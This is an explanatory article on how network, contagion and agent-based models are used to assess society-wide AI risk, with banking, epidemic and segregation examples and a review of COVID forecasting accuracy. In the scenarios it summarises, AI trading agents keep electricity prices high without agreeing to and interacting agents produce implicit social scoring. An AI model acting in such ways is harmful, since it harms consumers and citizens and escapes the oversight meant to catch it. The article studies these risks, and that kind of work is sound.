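# Network and complex-systems models of society-wide AI risk: what they predict and where they overreach

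## Networks, contagion models and agent-based models: the basics

Network and complex-systems models of AI risk are mathematical models and simulations of many interacting people, organisations and AI systems. Researchers use them to study harms that no single faulty system would cause, such as a false story passing from reader to reader or thousands of firms making the same mistake in the same week. Epidemiologists, analysts of bank failures and sociologists of crowds built most of these methods for their own purposes, before AI risk became a problem. Can researchers also use them to work out what AI will do to a society?

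Researchers try these models because studying the parts one by one may miss what matters. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2024) classes AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, which behave in surprising ways and cannot be understood by analysing their components in isolation. People who accept this still disagree about how much the borrowed models help, and hold roughly three views.

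Several possible effects of AI are in dispute. Many decision-makers may come to rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike (algorithmic monoculture), and so make the same mistakes. An outage at one AI provider may take down the services that depend on it. False stories written by AI may spread through a population like an infection. People who consult the same few assistants may drift towards the same opinions, which researchers study with opinion dynamics, mathematical models of how people change one another's opinions. What a population writes, thinks or decides may become less varied over time (homogenization). AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (AI agents) may pass errors to one another when they work in groups.

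### Networks

A network is a set of nodes and the links between them. The nodes might be people, banks or computer services, and the links might be friendships, loans or data connections. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above the average. Suppose Ana phones four friends who never phone each other. Ana has degree 4 and each friend has degree 1, so the average is 1.6 and Ana is the hub. If one friend drops out, the others can still pass news along through Ana, but if she drops out, they have no way to reach each other.

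Real networks often have this lopsided shape. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (Caccioli, 2025), a review of network models of banking crises, describes loan networks in which a few banks are highly connected hubs and many others have few links. In simulations, that shape makes a banking system sturdier when a randomly chosen bank fails and more fragile when the best-connected ones do. Links can also have a direction. When a borrower defaults, the loss passes from the borrower to the lender.

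### Simple contagion and the reproduction number

In simple contagion, each single contact has some chance of passing the thing on, as with a virus. The central quantity is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Spread grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. In the simplest epidemic model, R is the rate at which an infected person infects others multiplied by the time that person stays infectious, so 0.22 people a day for five days gives an R of 1.1.

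When R is near 1, small differences in its value have large effects. At R = 0.9, one case leads on average to 0.9 cases in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. Counting the first case, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 cases. At R = 1.1, the expected total grows without limit. The twentieth generation after the first case has on average 1.1 to the power 20, or about 6.7 cases, and the running total by then is about 64.

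These are averages, and a chain with R above 1 can still die out by chance in its first few steps. Real growth also stops eventually, because fewer and fewer people are left who can catch the disease. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for the simplest model, in which growth stops once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, where R is the value before anyone was immune. For an R of 1.1, that is one person in eleven. The paper also points out that R doesn't measure how long each generation takes. With the same R, twenty generations could take less than a day for a rumour that people repeat every hour and more than three months for a disease with a five-day cycle.

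Data often cannot distinguish an R of 0.9 from an R of 1.1, so they cannot show whether the spread is growing or shrinking. Modellers cannot observe R directly, so they infer it from events that happen days or weeks after infection, and each data source has its own delays and gaps. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) looks back at estimates for COVID-19 in England in September 2021. Models fitted to case counts put R between 0.98 and 1.15, which suggested a growing epidemic, while models fitted to hospital data put it between 0.80 and 0.93, which meant a shrinking one.

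In June 2020, R in North West England was estimated at 1.01, with a 51 percent probability that the true value was above 1. Pellis and colleagues report that local decision-makers used that estimate to justify keeping schools closed in Greater Manchester. Modellers who relied on death counts that spring also struggled to tell whether R was above 1. In *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control*, the plausible range for R included values above and below 1 until early or mid May, and a single week of extra deaths, most of them in care facilities, could shift it. Few social processes are as well recorded as COVID-19, which had a known cause and, in England, mass testing and a group of models running side by side.

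### Threshold contagion

Some ideas and habits spread to a person only after enough of their contacts have adopted them. This is called threshold contagion, or complex contagion. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) gives the example of high-risk social movements, where people want to see several others join before they do.

A dinner table illustrates the difference. Twelve people sit in a circle, and each notices the two nearest people on each side. If contact with one adopter is enough to persuade someone, a single adopter can eventually win over the table. If two are needed, a single adopter persuades nobody, as the textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) shows with a similar toy network. Two adopters in adjacent chairs convert the whole table in five rounds, but two who sit opposite each other convert no one. The placement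 of the first adopters therefore matters as well as their number. R is a poor guide because one case alone causes no new cases, even where a well-placed pair would reach everybody. A single link to a distant group can spread a virus or news very well, but it spreads threshold contagion badly because it supplies only one contact.

People in a crowd also have different thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before a given person does. If a crowd of 100 has one person who will riot unprompted, one who will riot after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99, everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one participant, because nobody else would join after seeing only one rioter. A survey would find the two crowds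 almost identical, so no one could predict the outcome from average attitudes, though anyone who knew every person's threshold could explain it afterwards.

In practice the line between the two kinds of contagion is blurred. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) models both kinds, and the cases between them, with two probabilities: the chance that a person adopts while below the threshold and the chance once the threshold is reached. If the two are equal, the contagion is simple. If the second is higher, contacts reinforce one another, and strict threshold contagion is the extreme case where the probabilities are 0 and 1. It is hard to tell which process produced a given spread. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) notes that researchers lacked a clear list of features that separate the two, and develops a tool to classify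 them from a single observed outbreak. A modeller who assumes the wrong process will look for the wrong early warnings.

### Agent-based models

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individuals follow written rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern that results. The most famous is a model of residential segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling ran by hand, with counters on a board. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) scatters two permanent, recognisable groups at random over a grid of 13 rows and 16 columns, with about a third of the squares empty. Everyone wants at least half of their immediate neighbours to belong to their own group, so an even mix is acceptable to all. Anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the nearest empty square that meets this demand, without looking ahead.

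In the worked example, 138 counters started with about half their neighbours from their own group (53 percent for one group, 46 percent for the other), and 43 were dissatisfied. When these moved, they made some contented counters dissatisfied, and those moved in turn. When the moving stopped, the average share of like neighbours was about four-fifths in one group and five-sixths in the other. The number of counters with no neighbours from the other group had risen from 13 to 54. The board had become sharply divided, although each counter's demand was mild and none required that much separation.

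The result depends on the numbers used in the model. When Schelling lowered the share of similar neighbors that each agent demanded from a half to about a third, the segregation was slight. *Combining segregation and integration* (2014) drops the assumption that everyone has the same tolerance and produces boards on which mixed and segregated areas coexist. Schelling warned that the quantities belonged to an artificial checkerboard and probably had no counterpart in the real world, though comparisons, such as what happens when a minority gets smaller, might carry over.

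In LLM-based simulation, a recent variant of agent-based modelling, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) decides what each simulated person does, replacing the written rule. The modeller no longer has to invent a rule for moving house, but has to trust that the language model's choices resemble those of people.

### Correlated failure and cascade

Correlated failures and cascades are two kinds of collective breakdown that look superficially alike. In a correlated failure, several systems fail on the same cases because they share a cause, with nothing passing between them. A cascade is a failure or message that passes from one node of a network to the next.

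Suppose ten banks hold the same mortgage bond, and the bond loses half its value because homeowners stop paying. All ten lose money on the same day, whether or not they have lent to each other. This is correlated failure, whereas in a cascade losses spread from bank to bank through loans. Suppose a bank has lent 20 million to other banks and has 4 million of equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If it lent equally to four banks, one default costs it 5 million, so it fails too and passes losses to its own lenders. With ten equal loans, one default costs it only 2 million, so it survives and passes on no losses.

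Adding links between banks can make the system either more or less safe, according to a well-known analysis by Gai and Kapadia that Caccioli reports. With very few links, a failure cannot spread far. With more links, vulnerable banks form chains, and one default can bring down a large part of the system. With many more, such collapses become rare again because each loan is small. The system is most deceptive when the number of links is just below the level at which collapses disappear altogether, because a collapse is then unlikely but takes down nearly every bank if it happens.

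Correlated failures and cascades can also reinforce each other. Banks that lose money on a bond they all hold may have to sell it, which lowers its price further and passes losses to the other holders. In a stress test of Austrian banks that Caccioli describes, loan defaults or falling asset prices might each do little damage alone, but together they could destabilise the system if the banks' holdings were similar enough. The two problems still need different remedies. Cutting links between banks or giving them larger buffers against losses can stop a cascade, but only variety in what they hold protects them from a common loss. With AI, two hospitals whose software misreads the same scan have a correlated failure, while a booking service that stops because the AI model it calls has stopped is part of a cascade.

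### Null models and out-of-sample prediction

A pattern means little until one knows how much of it chance would produce. A null model gives the amount of agreement or structure expected if the suspected effect were absent. Schelling's random starting board was a null model, which he printed partly to show readers how easily the eye finds "neighbourhoods" in pure noise. On that board, 13 counters had no neighbour from the other group, exactly the number chance would give. By the end there were 54, more than chance would give.

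The conclusion can depend on the choice of null model. Say two AI models each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong. If their errors were spread independently over all 100 questions, they would share one wrong question on average, so sharing five looks like evidence of a common flaw. But if 20 of the questions are hard and all the errors fall among those, the models would share five on average by chance alone.

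An out-of-sample prediction is tested on data that were not used to build or tune the model. This guards against adjusting a model until it fits what has already happened. One study in Caccioli's review used the 2007 balance sheets of American commercial banks to set up a model of losses through shared assets, then compared the failures it produced with the actual failures from 2008 to 2011. Caccioli concludes that the model had "some explanatory power". How strict this test was depends on whether the modellers fixed the size of the shock and the ease of selling assets before they looked at the failures.

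*An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues, 2015) tested Schelling's model on people. In the experiment, 399 Swedish high-school students moved coloured avatars around a shared grid under four scoring rules that matched the preferences in published simulations. As predicted, the students separated when the game rewarded similar neighbours, though slightly more than in the simulation, and mixed when it rewarded only diversity. In a third game, which rewarded mixed surroundings most but still favoured one's own colour over the other, the simulated agents segregated markedly but the students did not. In the last game, where either all-alike or all-different neighbours scored well, the students ended up more segregated than the simulated agents and scored lower.

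The students wanted points, as the model assumed, but they chose their moves differently. Simulated agents moved only when they had found a better square, whereas students moved whenever their score fell short of perfect and chose the new square more or less at random. When Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote those habits into the simulation, it matched the results better. This suggests where the original model went wrong, but the researchers chose the new rules after seeing the games, so an out-of-sample test would require new classes.

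### Explanation, conditional scenario, forecast

People use these models to make three kinds of claim, often without distinguishing them. An explanation is an account of why something happened or how it could have happened. A conditional scenario is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held, without a claim that they will. A forecast is a claim about what will happen.

Schelling's board model shows that segregation can arise even among people who would accept a mixed street, so a divided city is not proof of intolerant residents. The model does not by itself establish why any actual city is segregated. Schelling left out organised discrimination and sorting by income, and did not claim that they were weaker forces. The notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012) admires the model but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America. The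 pattern on the board cannot settle the dispute, because different rules produce much the same pattern. Schelling himself got a similar degree of segregation from counters that wanted a few neighbours of their own kind and were indifferent to the rest. Showing that a particular mechanism was at work requires direct evidence of it, such as records of who moved and why.

Calculating case numbers from R gives a conditional scenario. If R stays at 1.1 for twenty generations, the twentieth will have 6.7 cases on average, and no observation could refute that. A health official who announces 64 cases by Christmas is making a forecast, because the announcement also claims that R will stay where it is and that a generation lasts a certain number of days. Only a record of predictions tested on new data can justify confidence in such claims.

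A scenario is most easily mistaken for a forecast when it is used to give policy advice. Pancs and Vriend, whose 2007 simulation Tsvetkova and colleagues set out to test, found segregation even among agents who preferred diversity, and suggested that teaching people to value integration might do more harm than good. The simulation supported a claim about what happens if agents move by its rules, but the advice also assumed that people follow those rules, and participants in the classroom experiment did not. Tsvetkova and colleagues are cautious about their own evidence too, since moving house is far more expensive than moving an avatar during a two-minute game.

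## Three views of what these methods can do

Researchers disagree about which of these three kinds of claim the models can support about AI. Some argue that assessing society-wide risk requires modelling the whole system, because parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Sceptics answer that the models go further than the evidence supports. Others would use the models as central banks use stress tests, to find out what would break under stated conditions, not to make forecasts. The views overlap, and several of the strongest advocates of system-wide modelling also write frankly about the limits of simulation.

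### Modelling the whole system

The best-known case comes from banking. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May used models of food webs and epidemics to study how one bank's failure spreads to others. They also described how banks can fail together without one failure causing another. A prudent bank diversifies, dividing its money among many kinds of asset so that no single loss can ruin it. When every bank does this, they all end up holding much the same assets, and a loss large enough to ruin one ruins the rest.

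An example with two banks and two assets shows the problem. In any year, each asset has an 8 percent chance of losing 40 percent of its value and a 2 percent chance of losing 80 percent, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 30 percent of what it holds. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, it survives a 40 percent fall in one of them, because it loses only 20 percent overall. It fails only if at least one asset loses 80 percent or both lose 40 percent. This lowers each bank's chance of failing from 10 percent to 4.6 percent, so a supervisor who inspected either bank alone would approve of the change. But the banks now hold the same assets and always fail together, so the chance that both fail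 rises from 1 percent to 4.6 percent.

Bank supervisors inspected banks one at a time. Thomas Lux blamed economists for this in *Network theory is sorely required*, a comment that *Nature* printed with the Haldane and May paper. He argued that economists had modelled a "representative" bank or investor and neglected what happens between banks, and that regulators had followed them. Lux took the similarity to ecosystems seriously because similar patterns of connection can lead to similar behaviour in very different fields.

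Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They object that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon be interacting with one another. A system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. They expect networks of AI systems to be faster and more densely connected than human networks, and also larger, because software is easy to copy.

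Some of their evidence is mathematical. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. A single program that learns this way will, under modest conditions, settle on the best strategy. When several programs with different interests learn together, each one keeps changing the conditions to which the others are adapting, so they may cycle through strategies and never settle. Testing any one program alone would reveal no fault. Something similar can happen in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid and bidders therefore do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which automated bidders adapted to one another and failed to settle on these honest bids, which are what make the auction design attractive.

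They also ran a small experiment on chains of AI rewriting, in which GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and answered the questions after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was even, each rewrite lost only about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single rewrite might let pass. GPT-3.5 is now an old and weak model, and current ones would presumably lose less at each step. The experiment is a good argument for looking at the whole chain, but a weaker one for the claim that the whole is unpredictable from its parts, since the loss in one rewrite and the length of the chain would have been enough to roughly predict the result.

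Their main real-world case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while high-speed trading programs reacted to one another. Later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it.

Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024), in *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, extend the argument from AI systems to the institutions around them. Their example is school grading in the UK in 2020, when COVID-19 led the government to cancel exams. Teachers' predictions would have given 13.9 percent of students the top grade, A*, compared with 7.7 percent previously. To prevent this, and to treat schools equally, the exam regulator Ofqual set grades with a statistical model that used past results and each school's ranking of its own students.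 Ofqual had checked the model for bias, but about 40 percent of students still received at least one grade less than they could reasonably have expected. The worst predictions were concentrated in disadvantaged areas, and private-school students gained most. Kondor and colleagues argue that the assessors should have examined the school system as well as the algorithm, because a lost university place affects income, health and trust in government for decades. One could reply that an ordinary check of errors by postcode would have caught much of the problem without a complex-systems model.

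Kondor and colleagues, who hold this view, want risk assessors to include feedback and long-term effects, treat a wrong assessment as a risk in its own right, and involve the people affected. In the Ofqual case, students, parents and teachers could have tried out changes on a simulation before the regulator used the algorithm. The precedent comes from a British community that had opposed the Environment Agency's planned flood defences. Scientists and residents reworked the flood models together and developed a scheme to store water upstream, and the idea then became popular across the region.

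Hammond and colleagues ask for more technical measures. Evaluators would test AI systems in groups. Monitors would track how often AI systems interact with people and with each other, and which systems have become hubs. Developers would vary the underlying models and release updates gradually. In critical sectors, regulators could require AI systems to pause their interactions when behaviour goes outside set limits, as trading was paused during the 2010 flash crash.

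Legal criticism mainly targets the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object that this test looks at the capabilities of single models, whereas decades of research in finance looked at interactions. The threshold can miss a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure and catch a large one that few people use. They would ask how widely the harm reaches, whether it exceeds the sum of individual harms, whether it is reversible, and how far it can spread through connections.

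Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, criticise the Act for defining systemic risk by "reasonably foreseeable" effects, since cascades are hard to foresee. Their main demand is that regulators act early, because by the time they understand a spreading failure, it may be too late to stop it. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best early, when officials know least. This demand is the part of the view most open to criticism, because a regulator who acts before the data arrive is relying on the model. The view still has support from outside AI research. The ecologist Simon Levin, the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the security expert Bruce Schneier co-wrote *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI* (LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, 2024).

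### Models that outrun their evidence

Sceptics can accept everything in the banking example, but they doubt that researchers can tell, from the data they usually have, which interactions are at work in a society. One reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same outcome, which is called equifinality.

Suppose the share of firms using an AI tool follows an S-shaped curve over ten years, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few firms remain. Contagion could produce this curve. If managers copy other managers, the number of new users depends on how often users meet non-users, and the share of users follows a logistic curve. A falling price could produce nearly the same curve without any copying. If the price falls steadily, each firm buys once the price drops below what the tool is worth to it, and those values follow a bell curve, then the share of users follows a cumulative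 normal curve. With the same midpoint and suitably matched steepness, the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point, so it would be hard to tell them apart with a survey of firms.

A model that fits the adoption curve well may still wrongly predict what an intervention would do. Keeping managers apart, for example, would slow adoption if they copy one another but do nothing if they respond only to price. Schelling's checkerboard model has the same weakness, since quite different rules for moving house produced much the same segregation.

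Even with data on who knows whom, finding that people tend to adopt something soon after their friends do doesn't establish that they influenced each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. They ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. But the two may also have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller-coasters, which thrill-seekers tend to enjoy. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey will help to keep Ian safe if Joey inspired him, but not if they are friends because both seek thrills.

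Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, can look like influence. Suppose that half of 1,000 office workers are keen on new software and half are reluctant, but nobody has recorded which are which. Each worker names one friend, who shares the worker's attitude four times out of five. In any month, a keen worker who doesn't yet use an AI assistant has a 40 percent chance of starting, and a reluctant one has a 5 percent chance, regardless of what anyone else does.

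On average, 775 workers have not started after the first month, and 156 of them have a friend who has. In the second month, 27 percent of those 156 start, compared with 16 percent of the other 619. The rates differ because workers whose friends have started are more likely to be keen (99 of the 156, against 201 of the 619). Whatever their friends have done, 40 percent of keen workers and 5 percent of reluctant ones start. Someone who couldn't see the workers' attitudes might wrongly conclude that a friend's example raised the chance of starting by two-thirds.

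More data of the same kind would not help. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, observational data cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. They mention a careful study that matched users of an online service on 46 recorded characteristics, but a characteristic outside those 46 could still account for part of the apparent influence.

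Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who had reported that obesity spreads among friends, proposed a way around this problem. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared cause, such as a new fast-food restaurant, should affect both alike. An asymmetry in the data would point to influence. Shalizi and Thomas tested the idea on 400 simulated people with a hidden trait. People tended to befriend those like themselves and preferred to name friends near the middle of the trait's range. Each person's outcome depended only on their own trait, so there was no influence between friends. If the test were reliable, the asymmetry should have gone each way about equally often. Over 5,000 runs, it went in the direction expected from influence about 77 percent of the time.

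They found that the opposite mistake is also possible. In another simulation, people copied randomly chosen neighbours, who tended to belong to the same social group. After a while, people's groups predicted their choices, although group membership had no effect on those choices. The correlation changed sign within a single run. A survey taken at one moment would have suggested that the group caused the choice.

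The result means that many claims that something "spread through the network" rest on assumptions about what the researchers did not measure. It does not show that influence is rare. Researchers can detect influence by measuring the hidden trait or by running an experiment, for example by giving an AI assistant to randomly chosen workers and watching what their friends do.

Sceptics can also point to the claim that scale-free networks are close to universal, which many researchers accepted for nearly twenty years. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k to the power −a, where a is fixed. If a is 2.5, each doubling of k cuts the share of nodes by a factor of about 5.7, whether from 10 links to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Such a network has a few hubs with enormous numbers of links, which matter for contagion because they are both more likely to catch something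 and able to pass it to more others. When a is 3 or less, the average of the squared number of links grows without limit as the network gets larger. In standard models, this allows even a weakly infectious disease to spread.

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) checked whether nearly 1,000 networks from many fields were scale-free. For each, they fitted the power law, tested whether it was plausible, and compared it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, which can also have large hubs. Only 4 percent of the networks met their strictest standard, and 43 percent showed no direct or indirect evidence of being scale-free. Social networks were weakly scale-free at best, while a few biological and technological networks met the strictest standard.

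Defenders of scale-free networks objected to the test. *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) traces the whole result back to an earlier method for classifying networks, and notes that nobody knows how much data that method needs to be accurate. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) points out that every real network is finite, so its largest hubs are smaller than the formula allows. It compares samples of different sizes from the same network, a technique from the physics of phase transitions, and finds that many networks do fit the scale-free pattern. The paper also describes a reply by Voitalov and colleagues, who let nodes with few links depart from the power law and concluded that scale-free networks are not rare. *Scale-free networks* (2019), a page of links on the controversy, quotes Albert-László Barabási, a leading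 proponent of the idea, describing the study as "a cautionary tale on using search criteria that fails elementary tests". It also links to an article by Petter Holme, who thought that better terminology could remove much of the controversy.

Holme has a point, since the two sides were partly counting different things. But experts with data on a thousand networks can't agree on whether the shape is common, so modellers of AI risk shouldn't assume it for a network that nobody has mapped, such as the one linking AI providers to the services that depend on them. The strict version of the claim also did worst on social networks, which false stories would have to travel through.

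The sceptics' last argument is that the models' results depend on fragile assumptions. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky* (2011), Johnson criticised Haldane and May for basing policy suggestions on a toy model. He wrote that a paper plane is a good way to explain flight, but nobody would board one scaled up to the size of a 747. In models of this kind, a tiny change in the assumptions, or in what counts as a node, a link or an infection, can turn a stable system into an unstable one. In Gai and Kapadia's model, for example, adding loans between banks makes collapse first more likely and then less likely. Johnson wanted every policy suggestion to carry a "quantified health warning" based on statistical tests against the best financial data.

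For AI, the choice of model is even less settled. Hacker and colleagues cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario's argument that computer scientists, social scientists, risk engineers and lawyers can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways. Neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to choose among these models.

### Stress tests, not forecasts

A third group thinks that much of this criticism is aimed at prediction, a use of models that nobody needs to defend. Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, complained in *Why Model?* (2008) that people assume the purpose of a model is to predict. He listed sixteen other purposes, including explaining, guiding data collection, finding the plausible range of outcomes and training people for a crisis. He pointed out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes well, although it cannot be used to predict the day of the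 next one.

Epstein also argues that modelling is unavoidable. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is using a model whose assumptions are hidden and whose logic nobody has checked. When a modeller writes the assumptions down, other people can vary them and see which ones matter. On this view, an official who rejects a simulation of AI failures because its assumptions are uncertain will instead rely on assumptions that are just as uncertain and harder to see.

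Central banks do this routinely. In 2024, the US Federal Reserve asked what would happen to 31 large banks in a hypothetical scenario where unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 36 percent and commercial property prices fell by 40 percent. Unemployment stayed near 4 percent that year, but this did not count against the exercise, because the aim was to learn whether the banks could keep lending through a severe recession. A bank that would lose more of its capital in the scenario has to hold more capital now. Economists have run the same kind of exercise on payment systems.

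Some researchers already use scenarios for AI in this way. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) built one scenario around an electricity grid run by AI agents and another around social welfare. In the grid, trading agents may make prices swing by reacting alike, or may keep prices high without agreeing to. In the welfare scenario, interactions among AI agents produce an implicit form of social scoring. The study is explicitly exploratory and mainly offers a classification of risks. A grid operator can use it to decide what to look for, but it doesn't estimate how likely those risks are.

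Kondor and colleagues, for example, simulated a professional network of 2,000 people, 30 percent of whom belonged to a minority, in which people tended to link to their own group. PageRank, an algorithm that ranks people by how well connected they are to other well-connected people, placed the minority lower than its size would suggest. At each step, five links moved to new targets, more often to people with a high rank. After 60 steps, the minority's share of the top tenth (200 people) had fallen from 23.4 to 21.8 percent, an average loss of about three people. The effect was larger further down the ranking. At the start, the minority made up 30 percent of the group once the top 56 percent of people were included. By the end, reaching that share required including the top 71 percent.

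The simulation would be worth very little as a forecast for any actual profession. The researchers had evidence that people favour whatever ranks high, but the strength of the effect in a given network would have to be measured. In Complexity Science Hub's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks*, Fariba Karimi, one of the researchers, warns that long-term risks can grow exponentially, although the decline in their own simulation was slow. The simulation is still useful as a conditional scenario. It shows that a ranking can widen a gap even if the algorithm never uses group membership, which gives assessors a reason to watch where new links go. Kondor and colleagues recommend such models especially where it is "too risky to wait for the data".

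Critics reply that a scenario nobody can check can be used to justify anything. People who make only conditional claims can't be proven wrong, so they don't risk their credibility as forecasters do. Depending on the assumptions, a simulation can show AI bringing down the economy or doing no harm, and whoever commissioned the work can choose between the results. Hacker and colleagues report a related worry about what some scholars call "risk theatre" under the AI Act, in which companies carry out assessments and appear to have the risks under control, although nobody has established what the risks are.

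Official stress tests have misled people in this way. In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and passed 84 of them, including the two largest in Ireland. By November, Ireland needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. The test scenario had been too mild, and passing it made the banks look safer than they were.

Supporters answer that most of a scenario can be checked, even though the scenario never comes true. Other researchers can rerun the calculation to see whether the conclusion follows. They can test assumptions against data, for example by counting how many hospitals depend on the same AI provider. They can also vary the doubtful assumptions and report how often the conclusion still holds, which is close to the health warning Johnson asked for. People can debate how severe the shock should be before they know who will fail. In 2010, supervisors published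 enough about the test for analysts to complain immediately that it counted losses on government bonds only where banks held them for trading. Analysts would have found it much harder to criticise a supervisor's private opinion that the banks were sound.

This reply works where the data are good. Bank supervisors know what each bank owns and owes, and they can compare predicted losses on a type of loan with losses in past recessions. Nobody has a similar register of which services rely on which AI models, and there is no agreed measure of damage to public debate. Hammond and colleagues say the basic difficulty is making a simulation realistic enough to be predictive but simple enough to analyse. Because simulating a large population of the most advanced AI agents would cost too much, they suggest training smaller models to stand in for those agents within a narrow field. They also ask for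 studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Until such studies exist, an AI stress test can be used to compare remedies and find weak spots under its own assumptions, but it can't give the probability of a collapse or show that a system that passed is safe.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help answer, such as how well these methods have performed in the past. Epidemiologists and financial economists have used them for decades and have made many predictions that others could check. Good performance on new data would weaken the sceptics' case. If the models did well only for a few weeks ahead, or only after modellers had adjusted them, that would favour using them as stress tests.

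It is also unclear whether language models can stand in for people in simulations. A simulated person who sounds convincing may still respond wrongly to the new situations that a study of future AI examines.

People who worry about shared errors assume that models from different companies fail on the same cases more often than chance and the difficulty of the cases would explain. The dispute is mostly about the null model, meaning how many shared failures to expect from chance and difficulty alone. The risk of cascades depends on which services rely on which providers, whether they have a working substitute, and how long they can run without the AI. A network model can show that a chain reaction is possible, but a map of the actual connections is needed to tell whether it has a path to spread.

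False stories written by AI might spread from person to person like an infection, or they might mainly reach people who were already looking for them. In the second case, the example of the office workers, who did not influence each other at all, would be a better guide than an epidemic curve. The same problem affects claims about convergence. Opinion models can predict what happens when everyone consults the same assistant, but the predictions depend on assumptions about how people respond to advice. If writing has become more alike since ChatGPT appeared, researchers still have to separate the tool's effect from changes in who writes and what they write about.

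Groups of AI agents are the easiest case to test. Researchers can build the network, choose at random which agent receives a false message, and rerun the same group with one link removed, none of which they can do with a society.

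## The forecasting record outside AI

Epidemiologists, economists and others have published many predictions that can be checked against later data, so there is a partial record of how well these models forecast. A fair assessment compares each prediction with both the outcome and a simple baseline, because a complicated model is worth using only if it beats simple guesses. If a city has 100 deaths one week and 102 the next, a model that predicted 103 was accurate, but so was a guess that the number would stay the same.

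### Epidemics

The largest test is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory in Massachusetts launched in April 2020. Each week, academic groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts for the next four weeks, and the organisers combined them into an "ensemble" forecast. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. The baseline assumed that deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure, with a margin of uncertainty based on earlier week-to-week changes.

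Because forecasters gave ranges, the scoring had to penalise both vagueness and overconfidence. The score for a 95 percent interval, where lower is better, is the interval's width plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 40 times the distance it missed by. A forecast of 80 to 120 deaths scores 40 if 110 people die and 440 if 130 die. A narrower forecast of 95 to 105 scores only 10 if 100 people die, but 210 if 110 do. The full measure, the weighted interval score, combines the scores for intervals of several widths with the error of the central estimate.

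On this measure, the ensemble had 39 percent less error than the baseline, and it beat the baseline in every state. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline, and the worst had about three times its error. The true number fell within the ensemble's 95 percent intervals 90 percent of the time, but within those of three other models only about a third of the time. Rankings also varied widely by week and place, so an official who relied on one model chosen in advance would have been taking a considerable risk.

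Four-week forecasts had about 76 percent more error than one-week forecasts. For the two teams that also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, the 20-week error was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week error, mostly because their forecasts did not allow enough for a rise in deaths. The baseline, which assumed no change, got worse even faster than the models over the first month, so only 11 models beat it at one week but 19 did at four weeks.

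The models did worst when the trend was changing, which is when officials most need a forecast. They generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when deaths were falling. In some waves Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time.

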